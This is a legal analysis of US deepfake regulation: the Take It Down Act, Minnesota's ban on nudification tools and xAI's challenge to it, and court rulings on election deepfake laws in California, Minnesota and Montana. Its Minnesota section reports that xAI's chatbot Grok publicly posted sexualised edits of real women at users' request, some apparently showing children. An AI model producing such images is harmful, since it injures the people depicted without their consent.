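Platforms do not have to publish how many removal requests they receive, how many they grant or how many turn out to be false. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* urged them to add these figures to the transparency reports many already issue. Without them, neither the sponsors nor the critics can show whether the duty mostly removes abuse or also removes a lot of lawful material. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* found that Instagram's app directed American users to the detailed request form through a small note at the bottom of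 a screen. Meta, which owns Instagram, said it had complied for several months before the deadline.

The best data on the Act's wider effect come from before the removal duty began. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) covers three forums over 48 weeks, from November 2024 to September 2025. The House passed the bill on 28 April 2025, and a week later MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down after losing a service provider. The study used posting in other pornographic categories to estimate how many sexual deepfakes users would have posted without these events. Posting stayed at or above the estimate on all three forums, and requests for new deepfakes increased. One forum had more than six times as many deepfake contributors as MrDeepfakes had recorded.

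The study is good evidence that passing a law did not frighten these users into stopping. It cannot separate the effect of the bill from that of the shutdown, which probably sent some of MrDeepfakes' users to the other sites. Image generators also improved during those months, which could have increased the number of fakes without affecting other pornography. On one forum, the increase began before either event. Nobody had been convicted under the Act when the data ended.

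Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also found no sign that the forums were taking material down. Since May 2026, the Act has given the operators of such forums a reason to start, if the FTC can identify them and collect a penalty. One of the three forums, the anonymous message board 4chan, was not among the 15 companies Ferguson wrote to before the deadline.

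## Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

The forums that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied catered to people who went looking for sexual deepfakes. At the end of December 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, made them much easier to create on a mainstream social network by letting users of X edit posted pictures with its chatbot, Grok. Users asked Grok to put women in bikinis or underwear, and Grok posted the results in public replies.

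The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. The group took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images, classed 65 per cent of the sample as photorealistic and sexualised, and applied that share to the whole. The sampling error on the 3 million is only about 30,000 either way. The figure for children is based on roughly 100 images in the sample, so it could easily be a fifth too high or too low.

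The definition of "sexualised" is a bigger problem than the sampling. The group counted people in swimwear as sexualised and did not look at what users had asked for, so the total mixes edits of real women with pictures of people who do not exist. The estimate is good evidence of how fast the tool worked, but it does not show how many people Grok undressed against their will. RAINN, which runs the National Sexual Assault Hotline, gave Minnesota legislators the figures in March 2026, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

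### Old laws and new ones

Most early responses relied on laws that were not written for image generators. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026 under the Online Safety Act. The European Commission followed two weeks later under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. California's attorney general told xAI to stop, partly under the state's general law on unfair business practices. By then X had limited image generation to paying subscribers, and it soon announced a block on edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

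Victims also sued. The Minnesota Attorney General lists a class action by five children, suits by two Arkansas families whose daughters were under 15, and a claim by a British MP who had criticised Musk. Grok users had made pictures of the MP being drugged for a sexual assault. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses in these and other cases.

New laws followed, and Minnesota's ban is stricter than those of England or the EU. England's offence of supplying a tool for fake nudes took effect in June. In May, negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member states agreed to add a ban to the AI Act, with a compliance date of 2 December 2026. The EU ban would cover systems made to produce intimate pictures of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that a company sells without reasonable safeguards against that use.

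### What the Minnesota act forbids

Minnesota's bill began before the Grok episode. In June 2024 Molly Kelley learned that a close family friend had taken pictures from her social media and turned them into pornography. He had done the same to about 80 Minnesota women, according to MPR News' *Minnesota poised to become first in the nation with AI nudification ban* (2026). Kelley and two others took the idea of a ban to the legislature. Minnesota already had laws against sharing sexual deepfakes, but they did not cover someone who made them and kept them private.

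The bill, House File 1606, passed the Senate 65 to 0 and the House 132 to 1. The governor signed it on 7 May 2026, and it took effect on 1 August. The ACLU of Minnesota often opposes speech restrictions, but its *HF 1606* (2026) records that it supported the bill in February.

The Minnesota House of Representatives' *H. F. No. 1606* applies to anyone who "owns or controls a website, application, software, program, or other service". That person must not allow a user to access, download or use the service to "nudify" a picture or video. The act does not make the user liable. If Norma Pell's enemy had made the nude image of her in Minnesota, the company running the service would owe the penalty, and he could be liable only under the state's other laws.

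The act defines nudifying as altering or generating a picture so that it depicts an "intimate part" that the original picture of an identifiable person did not depict. The result must also be "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" the intimate part belongs to that person. An earlier Senate version, the Minnesota Legislature's *SF1119* (2025), joined these two conditions with "or", so it could have covered crude fakes.

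However, the definition of "intimate part" became broader. The 2025 bill took it from the state's civil law on sexual deepfakes, where it covers only the genitals, pubic area, anus and a woman's nipple. The act takes it from Minnesota's sexual assault law, where it covers the genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast. That list is sensible for a law about touching, since touching someone through clothing can be assault, but it is very broad for pictures. Most beach photographs show an inner thigh, and "breast" in that law is not limited to women.

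Minnesota does not deny that the ban is broad. In its brief, the state compared a competitive swimmer photographed in a Speedo with a fully clothed person whose image software has altered to show them in one, and wrote that the ban covers the second. It reasoned that the swimmer chose what to show and the clothed person did not.

The act has no exception for consent. Suppose an online shop lets a customer upload her own photograph and see herself in a swimsuit. She wants the picture, nobody else sees it, and the shop has good reason to make it realistic. On the state's own reading of the act, the shop has probably broken the law. According to the brief, a consenting adult who wants a nude picture can take one. That is reasonable for nudes, but it doesn't help a customer deciding whether to buy the swimsuit, or a patient who wants to see how she might look after breast surgery.

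The act also has no mental state requirement for the basic violation. A company is liable whether or not it knew what the user was doing, and even if it tried to prevent such use.

### The exemption for skill

The act exempts services that require "technical skill" from the user. Davis and Pampuch (2026), in *Act Summary Chapter 72*, explain for the Minnesota House that this means a substantial application of technological or artistic skill by a human who directs and controls the output. The legislature presumably meant to exempt Photoshop, which the state's brief uses as its example of a lawful alternative.

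This exemption makes the act AI-specific in practice, although its main prohibition would fit any software. If one man made a nude of Pell by typing a sentence and another made the same image by spending an evening with a photo editor, only the first man's toolmaker would be liable, though Pell's injury would be the same. The state draws this distinction because of volume, which is a good reason, since the second man couldn't make 80 such pictures in a morning. One of the women who testified said a 12-year-old could now make a fake of a classmate while walking between lessons.

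Courts would have trouble with the tools in between. Photoshop now includes generative features that replace part of a picture on request. An open-weight model may take skill to install but none to use, and the definition concerns skill in "directing, shaping, or controlling the output". A user might also spend an hour refining a prompt when the service doesn't require it. On the most natural reading, the exemption protects a feature only if users need skill to get the forbidden result from it. Improvements that reduce the skill required would then bring more software under the ban, even if the statute and users' aims stayed the same.

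### What a violation costs

The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and an injured person can sue for damages. Many image generators return several pictures for one request, so the total penalty depends on whether a court counts each request or each picture as a use.

| Pictures | Maximum if each picture is a separate use | Maximum if each use produces four pictures |
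|---|---|---|
| 10 | $5 million | $1.5 million |
| 1,000 | $500 million | $125 million |

At its estimated pace in January, Grok made 1,000 sexualised images in a little over five minutes, although the act would have covered only some of them. Five hundred million dollars is also close to what SpaceX set aside for all its possible losses. A court does not have to impose the maximum, and the Constitution forbids excessive fines. But a company deciding whether to offer an image editor in Minnesota still has to plan for a possible penalty several times larger than any likely profit from the editor.

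The Take It Down Act's penalty for platforms is about a ninth of Minnesota's maximum, and it applies only when a platform has received a valid removal request and ignored it.

### xAI goes to court

xAI sued Keith Ellison, Minnesota's attorney general, on 27 July 2026. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, an entry in a tracker of lawsuits against state AI laws, lists only First Amendment grounds. xAI therefore does not seem to be relying on Section 230, just as Google left it out of its motion against Starbuck.

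The company conceded that the state has a legitimate interest in stopping people from distributing fake nudes without consent, but argued that the act goes much further. The act covers pictures with no nudity, such as a satirical image of a male politician as a shirtless strongman. It has no exceptions for political, artistic, medical or educational work, or for consent. It also punishes companies that forbid nudification and enforce the rule.

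xAI also argued that existing laws on sharing, namely Minnesota's own deepfake statute and the Take It Down Act, were less restrictive options. Under strict scrutiny this argument could decide the case.

Minnesota answered that those laws had plainly failed, since the images proliferated while they were in force. It compared them to putting out buckets instead of stopping a leak. A law on sharing helps only if someone finds the picture and can identify who posted it, and according to legislative testimony, more than half of victims do not know who targeted them. The state also argued that the injury occurs when the image is created, because a stranger already has the picture by then.

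This reply is strong against the alternatives xAI named but much weaker against those that would keep the toolmaker liable. Minnesota could have added a consent exception, returned to the narrower definition of an intimate part, or given companies England's defence of having taken all reasonable steps. With any of these changes, the state could still pursue toolmakers instead of having to pursue anonymous users. If strict scrutiny applies, the state will have to explain why a law with all three changes would protect women less well, and for the first two it is hard to think of a reason.

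The state first argued that strict scrutiny does not apply. It described the ban as a rule about what a tool can do, like a ban on selling lock picks, and said that only Grok's users speak. xAI had helped this argument by calling Grok's image generator a "tool" and a "product" and by referring to images "that users create". But the ban lets an editor add a hat and forbids the same editor from removing a shirt, which looks much like a content-based rule. Courts have not settled whether calling the rule a product feature changes the analysis.

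The state also claimed that the act does not cover parody, because the act applies only to realistic pictures and parody must not fool anyone. But the act's test is whether the body looks like the politician's own. A viewer could think a strongman's chest on a politician looks real and still understand that the picture is a joke.

Another case the state cites may help xAI. In *MGM Studios v. Grokster* (2005), a file-sharing case, the Supreme Court recognised that suing the distributor of a tool may be the only practical way to stop mass infringement. Minnesota quoted this with good reason, since it supports targeting toolmakers. But the Court went on to hold distributors liable if they promoted their software for infringement. That is a test of intent, so the decision gives much less support to liability without proof of fault.

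Minnesota's best procedural argument was that xAI had to show that the act's unconstitutional applications were substantial compared with its legitimate ones, because xAI was challenging the whole act before anyone had enforced it. xAI offered few examples of lawful pictures the act would affect and did not say how many there were. By contrast, it gave figures for abuse. In 2026 alone, it had suspended 50,000 accounts and made more than 70,000 reports to the national clearing house for child exploitation, and 244 people had been arrested.

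### Two refusals and a one-sentence order

The district court refused to block the act and left these arguments for later. On 31 July Judge Donovan Frank denied an emergency order because xAI had asked for it only three days before the act took effect and nearly three months after the governor signed it. He heard the company's request for a preliminary injunction in August and denied it on 4 September, again mainly because of the delay. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes his finding that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State". MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce antinudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports that Frank called the constitutional issues "complex".

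xAI appealed the same day. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, stopped enforcement while it considers the appeal. CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* describes a one-sentence order with no reasons.

A single sentence reveals little about the judges' reasoning. Courts normally ask whether the party seeking such a pause is likely to win, so the order is some evidence that the judges saw merit in xAI's case. But they may equally have thought that a few months' delay would harm the state less than enforcement would harm the company. Earlier in 2026, the same court held in *Maixner v. Eidsness* that even a First Amendment plaintiff must separately prove irreparable harm, which Frank had found missing.

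The pause may also be narrower than headlines suggested. In its motion, xAI asked for protection from enforcement against itself, and the attorney general is the only defendant. A woman who sued another nudification service for damages under the act could argue that the order does not apply to her case. The appeal was still pending in early November.

### What changed in Grok

Grok had changed in Minnesota before Frank's September ruling, according to *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026), an article on the technology site eWeek. So the act affected a large company's product within about five weeks of taking effect, without a penalty or a judgment on its validity.

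xAI's larger claim was a prediction. As Jeff Kosseff, a First Amendment scholar who was about to join the University of Minnesota, summarised it, the company said it could not offer the technology in the state while it faced half a million dollars in liability per image. Its own sworn evidence points to a smaller effect. An xAI declaration described the image-editing feature as something the company can switch off selectively, and the state argued from this that any financial harm would be minor.

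The amount of lawful expression that a change of this kind removes depends on how much more the act forbids than xAI's existing rules did. xAI told the court that it forbids users from nudifying real people. If it enforced that rule perfectly, the act would remove only the pictures that xAI's rules allow and Minnesota's do not, such as that of the shirtless politician. In practice, a company that fears the penalty will also block requests that merely resemble forbidden ones.

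### Liability without a state of mind

Kosseff thinks xAI has strong arguments, and one of his main reasons is that the act has no mental state requirement. In MPR News' *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), he described the act as basically strict liability and said it could chill a whole technology in pursuit of a worthy goal. He thought the lack of a consent exception was probably even more important, since most laws on intimate images have one. He also thought Minnesota was in a better position than California was when defending its election deepfake law, because political speech gets more protection than fake nudes.

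Kosseff was less sure whose speech is at stake. It could be the company's, the prompting user's, or that of the person who receives the picture, since the Supreme Court recognises a right to receive information. He guessed that courts will protect some combination of the three, which would undercut Minnesota's argument that xAI itself is not expressing anything. By November, in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, Kosseff (2026) was treating the appeal as a chance to settle what state of mind an AI company must have before a state can hold it liable.

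The Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Smith v. California* (1959). Los Angeles had made it a crime for a bookseller to stock an obscene book, even if he did not know what was in it. Obscenity has no constitutional protection, but the Court still struck the ordinance down. It reasoned that a bookseller who was liable for every book would sell only the ones he had read, so customers would lose lawful books along with the obscene ones. The case complicates Minnesota's defense, which relies heavily on the point that much of what its act covers is child pornography, obscenity or something equally unprotected, because the obscene books in *Smith* were unprotected too.

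Minnesota can distinguish the bookseller case in two ways. First, the ordinance carried a jail sentence, while the act is civil. Second, a bookseller could not read every book, but an AI company makes each picture itself and can check it with software before the user sees it. This second distinction is only as strong as the company's filters. A company that blocked 99.9 per cent of a million attempts would still face $500 million in liability for the remaining 1,000. A rival with no filter would face $500 billion, and neither could pay. If careful and careless firms both face ruin, it makes sense for both to remove the feature, including for the swimwear shop's customers.

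There are good reasons to hold companies strictly liable for the harm they cause. A woman suffers the same injury whether or not the company was careful, and a company that must pay for every injury has reason to look for precautions no judge would think of. But these reasons concern harm, so they do not justify making a company pay half a million dollars for a picture that the person in it requested.

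### Suing the toolmaker under general law

A victim can sue the maker of an image generator without a special statute. She can claim that the company was negligent, which requires proving that it owed her a duty of care and breached it, or that its product was defective. Middle Tennessee State University's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* notes that plaintiffs in AI cases often rely most heavily on product liability, because negligence requires them to prove more.

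A plaintiff would usually claim a design defect. In many states, the plaintiff has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. xAI's own declaration that it can switch off the editing feature selectively looks like strong evidence that a safer Grok was feasible. Some courts have also become willing to treat AI software as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a product-liability claim over a chatbot app proceed.

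The type of injury is a harder problem. Product liability developed around physical injuries from products such as exploding bottles and faulty brakes, and courts are often reluctant to apply it to distress or humiliation without physical harm. The company will also blame the user, who chose the victim and typed the request. That defence is weaker if the misuse was foreseeable, and xAI would have difficulty arguing that misuse after January 2026 was not.

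Defect claims also raise the mental state question. Nina Brown, a media-law professor, has argued that a model could be defective if its design made defamatory output likely, for instance because its maker failed to test it. A reviewer in Jotwell liked the theory but doubted that it would survive *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that a state must show at least recklessness to punish threats. The same doubt applies to a defect claim about fake nudes, but it should be less of a problem for a plaintiff than for Minnesota, because she has to prove a bad design, which is at least close to proving fault.

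A suit can stall on procedural questions before a court considers the tool's design. One dispute in the California litigation against xAI is over the company's terms of service. Eric Goldman told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, that courts are "inconsistent" about whether updated terms bind users, and that much depends on how the screen looks. A victim who has never used Grok can answer that they never agreed to the terms, but a victim with an X account may not be able to.

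The legal scholar Gideon Parchomovsky has proposed manufacturer liability in this field. The standard economic argument for such a rule, which Guido Calabresi developed for accidents, is that whoever can prevent a loss most cheaply should bear it. For a fake nude, that is very probably the company that can refuse the request. The victim could prevent it only by removing every photograph of herself from the internet, and the police have to find the user first.

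| | Minnesota's act | England's supply offence | Design-defect claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a general-purpose tool is covered | Whenever it nudifies a picture, unless the user needs technical skill | If a reasonable person would think the supplier provides it for fake nudes | If a safer design was feasible |
| Does consent matter? | No | Yes | Yes, since a willing subject has no injury |
| Position of a careful company | Liable | Has a defence if it took all reasonable steps | Usually not liable |
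| What it faces | Up to $500,000 a use, plus damages | Up to three years in prison for an offender | Damages for proven injury |

Minnesota's act is the easiest of the three to use against Grok. Under Tennessee's "primary purpose" test for cloning tools, xAI could have defended itself by citing coloring pages and restored family photographs, two of the uses it described to the court. Minnesota's act doesn't allow that defense, but as a result it also covers every general image editor on the market. A legislature could keep most of the act's benefit by writing the design-defect standard into a statute. A company would be liable for a realistic nude made without consent if it had failed to take reasonable precautions, and the victim could recover a fixed sum without proving physical injury. The statute would not need a clause on technical skill, because a court could consider how much work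 the software left to the user when deciding what precautions were reasonable.

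## Election deepfake laws in California, Minnesota and Montana

The California election deepfake law that Jeff Kosseff compared with Minnesota's nudification ban failed in court in August 2025. Federal judges have since ruled against similar laws in Hawaii and Montana. Minnesota also has an election deepfake law, a criminal ban that is harsher than California's. It survived its first challenge because the politician who sued had waited too long.

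By June 2026, more than 30 states had passed laws on AI-generated media in political advertising, but Congress had passed none, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026).

### The Harris parody and two California laws

On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a mock advertisement for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign. In it, an AI copy of her voice says, "I was selected as the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls had labelled the video a parody, but Elon Musk reposted it on X without the label. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, replied that manipulating a voice like this "should be illegal", as Spoto (2025) reported in *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*. Newsom signed two bills on 17 September. Kohls sued minutes later, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page by the Hamilton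 Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him.

AB 2839 barred people from knowingly and with malice distributing a "materially deceptive" election message in the 120 days before an election if it was reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. Material was deceptive if someone had digitally made or altered it so that a reasonable person would take it for an authentic record. The law also covered fakes of election officials and voting machines that could undermine confidence in a result. Satire was lawful only with a label disclosing the manipulation, in text at least as large as any other on the screen.

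AB 2655 required large online platforms to give users a way to report election deepfakes, to remove the most harmful ones within 72 hours of a report, and to label others.

### Content, viewpoint and speaker

Fifteen days after Kohls sued, Judge John Mendez provisionally blocked AB 2839. He struck it down on 29 August 2025, by which time the Babylon Bee, a satirical website, had joined the case. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Mendez found the law content-based because it covered only false depictions of certain subjects, such as candidates and ballots. He also found that it discriminated by viewpoint, since it banned fakes that made a candidate look corrupt but allowed ones that made her look heroic. Finally, he found that it favoured some speakers, because candidates could post labelled fakes of themselves and broadcasters could air labelled fakes of others, but a label did not protect an ordinary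 citizen with a serious message.

The finding on viewpoint can be reconciled with defamation law, which also punishes harmful falsehoods and ignores flattering ones, but protects everybody. In *R.A.V. v. St. Paul* (1992), the Supreme Court explained that a government may ban libel but may not ban only libel that criticises the government. A law that shields only candidates, officials and the voting system from damaging fakes comes fairly close to that example.

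California argued that the deepfakes it had banned were close enough to defamation or fraud to lose First Amendment protection. The argument was reasonable, since the law required the same actual malice that a public figure must prove in a libel case. Mendez answered that fraud requires a victim who relied on the lie and was harmed by it, but AB 2839 required only a likelihood of harm. The harm could also be to "electoral prospects", which libel law does not protect.

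He objected most to the range of people who could sue. Only the person libelled can sue for libel, but anyone who received the Harris video could have sued Kohls or anyone who reposted it for damages and legal fees. In a close race, thousands of a candidate's supporters would have had the right and a motive to sue her critics.

### Less restrictive alternatives

Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting its elections, and cited the fake Biden robocalls as an example of the danger. The law failed because the state had not shown that less restrictive measures would be inadequate. He noted that people harmed by deepfakes can already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement. California could also have let only injured candidates sue, or paid to educate the public. A narrower law might have covered lies that actually cause voter intimidation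 or interference, or false statements about when, where and how to vote.

Existing claims do not cover every harmful deepfake. A forged recording of Norma Pell announcing that she has quit the race may make her lose the election without damaging her reputation, so she may have no libel claim. Copyright law and many states' publicity laws would not help her either. The narrower law that Mendez described, which covers voting procedures, is a better answer. A candidate's withdrawal is not strictly a voting procedure, but it is a checkable fact about the ballot, so a legislature could add it to such a law without regulating opinions about the candidate.

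### Too late to reply

California mainly replied that other remedies come too late. Its expert testified that political deepfakes are "sticky", spread too quickly for governments to counteract, and can confuse people into not voting. A candidate who wins a libel suit a year after losing an election receives damages, but the election result doesn't change.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that supported the state, compared AB 2839 with laws against impersonating officials and misusing a person's likeness. According to Mendez, EPIC conceded that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly". The comparison still helps the state, because an impostor also weakens the victim's ability to reply. If Pell records a denial, voters have two recordings of the same voice and must decide which to believe.

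Mendez had little evidence that corrections would reach voters before they voted. He relied on the challengers' expert, who said that Community Notes, X's system for user-written corrections, and X's chatbot Grok were fact-checking tools already in use. Even widespread use does not show that corrections arrive in time. But strict scrutiny puts the burden of proof on the state, and Mendez found no sign that California had explored the alternatives before choosing a ban.

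The timing argument also justifies much less than California enacted, because a candidate has plenty of time to respond during most of a 120-day period. In the last few days before an election, a court order under AB 2839 might also have come too late. Kohls's injunction took 15 days, which is quick for a federal court. A judge can issue an emergency order sooner, but would have to decide within hours whether a political video is a lie, perhaps without hearing from its maker. The Biden calls went out on a Sunday evening before a Tuesday vote. If they had been posts on a platform, AB 2655's 72-hour deadline would have expired the day after the polls closed.

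### The joke and its label

Mendez also found AB 2839 unconstitutionally vague, because nobody can reliably predict what will harm a candidate's prospects. For example, a fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might please her supporters but repel everyone else. When he asked whether AB 2839 covered the Harris parody, the state's lawyer took no position, even though that video had led the governor to call for such a law.

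The label requirement for satire did not keep Mendez from ruling against the law. California compared it with rules that political advertisements disclose who paid for them, which courts review less strictly. Mendez thought that forcing comedians to add words to their work was different. He wrote that a compulsory label on a parody "would kill the joke", and he thought the required lettering would often fill the whole screen.

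*AI Restrictions in Political Ads* attributes the defeats in California and Hawaii to a failure to exempt satire. That is too narrow a reading of Judge Mendez's opinion, since an exemption would not have cured the law's discrimination by subject and viewpoint or its vague test of harm. His injunction protects only the people who sued, so California could still try to enforce AB 2839 against others, though they would cite his opinion in their defense.

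### Section 230 and the appeal

Mendez had ruled against AB 2655 on 5 August 2025 for a different reason. X's law firm, Cahill (2026), says it persuaded him that the law treated platforms as publishers of other people's content, which Section 230 forbids. Congress, unlike a state, can make exceptions to a federal statute, so the removal duty in the Take It Down Act is in a stronger position than California's, even though the federal deadline is shorter.

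California appealed to the Ninth Circuit in September 2025 and asked the court to reinstate AB 2655 in its opening brief, filed in January 2026. X's answer, which MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* quotes, relied on an earlier Ninth Circuit statement that Section 230 protects "all publication decisions, whether to edit, to remove, or to post". Kohls, the Babylon Bee and Rumble, a video platform, added First Amendment arguments in March 2026. The court could therefore uphold the result on Section 230 alone, without addressing deepfakes and free speech.

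### Minnesota: a challenge that came too late

Minnesota's law, passed in 2023, makes it a crime to share a deepfake in order to hurt a candidate or influence an election. The prosecution must prove that the person knew it was a deepfake or recklessly ignored the possibility, that the individual depicted did not consent, and that the sharing took place within a set period before the vote. A second offence within five years can bring up to five years in prison. Labelling a deepfake is not in itself a defence, but the law covers only fakes realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe. The fake must also depend mainly on technical means "rather than the ability of another individual" to do an impression, so the law excludes human impressionists more explicitly than most deepfake laws do.

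Kohls also sued in Minnesota in September 2024, with Mary Franson, a Republican state representative. The trial judge held that Kohls could not bring the case because the law did not cover his videos, which carried parody labels. Mendez later reached the opposite conclusion about the same Harris video under California's law. The rulings differ partly because the statutes differ and partly because California had told Mendez that a voter might have thought the video was real.

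The Minnesota judge also refused to consider a sworn statement from the state's expert on misinformation, a Stanford professor, after he admitted that it cited nonexistent articles, which ChatGPT had generated. The state lost some of its evidence that counter-speech does not work well against deepfakes.

On 9 February 2026 the Eighth Circuit ruled against Franson's request for a preliminary injunction. Law360's *8th Circuit Affirms Standing, Denial Of Relief In Political Deepfake Case* (2026) reports that the court held she had standing but had waited too long. Chief Judge Steven Colloton wrote that her 16-month delay undercut the "sense of urgency" such a request needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). xAI's first two requests against the nudification ban also failed because of delay. The state could still enforce the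 election law after the ruling, though the court did not endorse it.

X filed its own suit against the Minnesota law in 2025, but the Section 230 argument that had worked in California failed. California's AB 2655 regulated how platforms handled their users' posts, while Minnesota's statute doesn't mention platforms and would apply to X only as it would to anyone else who disseminates a deepfake.

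### Montana: pride flags and a petrol pump

Dan Bartel, a former Montana legislator, runs a political committee that sends voters leaflets about politicians' records. Its leaflets for the 2026 primaries included AI-generated images of two candidates with pride flags and badges stating their pronouns, as a comment on bills they had supported. Another image showed a candidate holding a petrol pump that poured out banknotes, with the price listed as an "Arm" and a "Leg". Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026) describes the pump image as criticism of a vote to raise fuel taxes. Three candidates complained to the state's Commissioner of Political Practices.

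They relied on a 2025 law against unlabelled deepfakes of candidates and parties in the 60 days before voting begins. Bartel's lawyers describe it in Monforton and Schulman (2026), *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. The law covers synthetic content made with intent to injure a candidate's or party's reputation "or otherwise deceive a voter". Distributors are liable if they "knew or should have known" that the content was a deepfake, a lower standard than California's. A candidate can win up to $10,000 without proving any loss, and repeated violations can lead to a felony charge. The law exempts satire but does not define it.

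KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI generated political content heard in federal court* reports that the commissioner, Chris Gallus, eventually concluded that the leaflets were satire and needed no label. The lawsuit continued because he had made no promise about Bartel's future leaflets. The petrol pump is obviously a joke, but a realistic picture of a candidate holding a pride flag could persuade a voter that she had marched in a parade. Montana's exemption requires a state official to decide during a campaign whether such a picture is satire.

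On 16 September 2026 Judge Susan Watters barred Montana from enforcing the law against Bartel and his committee. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, she held that the law restricted speech based on its content and viewpoint and was not narrow enough. She limited the injunction to the plaintiffs because of *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court restricted orders that protect people who have not sued. Lutey (2026) notes in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* that her order allowed the leaflets Bartel had planned for the November election.

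The viewpoint problem is a little less clear in Montana than in California. Montana's law also seems to cover flattering deepfakes that deceive voters, because it includes the words "or otherwise deceive". But it requires only an intention to injure for an attack, and an intention to deceive for a flattering fake, so Montana still made it easier to punish criticism than praise.

### AI or political lies?

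Very little of this reasoning depends on AI. Courts had struck down technology-neutral laws against political falsehood for years before voice cloning was possible, and the opinions on deepfakes rely on those cases. In *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014), the Eighth Circuit rejected a Minnesota law against false statements about ballot measures. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2016), another appeals court struck down Ohio's ban on lies about candidates, after an anti-abortion group planned a billboard accusing a congressman of supporting taxpayer-funded abortion. Mendez also cited a 2023 decision against a North Carolina law on "derogatory reports" about candidates.

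The best reason to treat deepfakes differently from other campaign speech is that they are forged evidence. Voters expect campaigns to exaggerate and can discount their claims about an opponent, but they have less reason to doubt a recording of the opponent's own words. Judges might one day accept a narrow law on that basis. But the same reasoning would apply equally to a skilled impressionist imitating a candidate over the telephone, which Minnesota's law does not cover.

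Deleting the references to digital content from AB 2839 would not have saved it, because the law would then have covered more political speech and conflicted more directly with *281 Care* and *Alvarez*. The judge in Hawaii's case, like Mendez, objected to how the law defined harm. According to The Washington Times (2026), she said enforcement would depend on the "value judgments and biases" of an agency. The same objection would apply to a law about hand-drawn leaflets. Minnesota has not yet had to defend its deepfake law against *281 Care*, but federal judges there will have to follow that decision if they reach the merits.

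### Bans and labelling duties

*AI Restrictions in Political Ads* lists Maryland and Texas among the states that prohibit deceptive deepfakes outright, and New Mexico and Mississippi among those that only require a label. Labelling is more common. Several of the laws being challenged in court combine the two approaches.

| Law | Effect of a label | Who can enforce it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
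| California AB 2839 | Makes satire lawful, along with some fakes by candidates and broadcasters | Officials and anyone who receives the material | Struck down; injunction protects the plaintiffs |
| California AB 2655 | Platforms must label some posts and remove others | Officials and candidates | Blocked under Section 230; on appeal |
| Minnesota (2023) | None in itself | Prosecutors; candidates can seek an injunction | Injunction refused because of delay |
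| Montana (2025) | Makes the deepfake lawful | The commissioner, prosecutors, candidates and parties | Blocked for the plaintiffs |

Minnesota's ban gives speakers the least choice of these laws, yet it has done best in court. That result is misleading because the ban has survived on a point of procedure. Montana's law failed even though a speaker could comply with it by adding a sentence. If a court considers Minnesota's law on its merits, as Watters did with Montana's, it may well fare worse.

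Montana's required disclaimer was also unusually harsh. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) describes it as a disclaimer for negative advertisements. Bartel would have had to print that his leaflet showed conduct that "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful", which is an odd description of a pump full of banknotes and close to calling himself a liar. A short notice that an image was made with AI would interfere much less with the message.

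A labelling law would be most likely to survive a court challenge if it covered only paid advertising, required a brief factual notice and applied to praise as well as attacks. The state could then rely on *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a requirement that advertisements disclose who paid for them. Mendez rejected that comparison for satire, and he also faulted California for labelling jokes more strictly than serious deception. A general rule for paid advertisements would remove that unequal treatment and partly answer his objection to the comparison. It would still compel political speech, so it might face strict scrutiny. In July 2026 Monforton and Schulman counted only two courts that had ruled on the First Amendment question, both in cases about prohibitions, so simple labelling duties remain largely untested.

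### Labels in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, according to a count reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (Nieman Lab, 2026). This was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which implies a 2024 total of about $60,000. The 2026 total is large, but the ratio is a poor measure of growth because the 2024 baseline was so small. About 90 per cent of the advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups.

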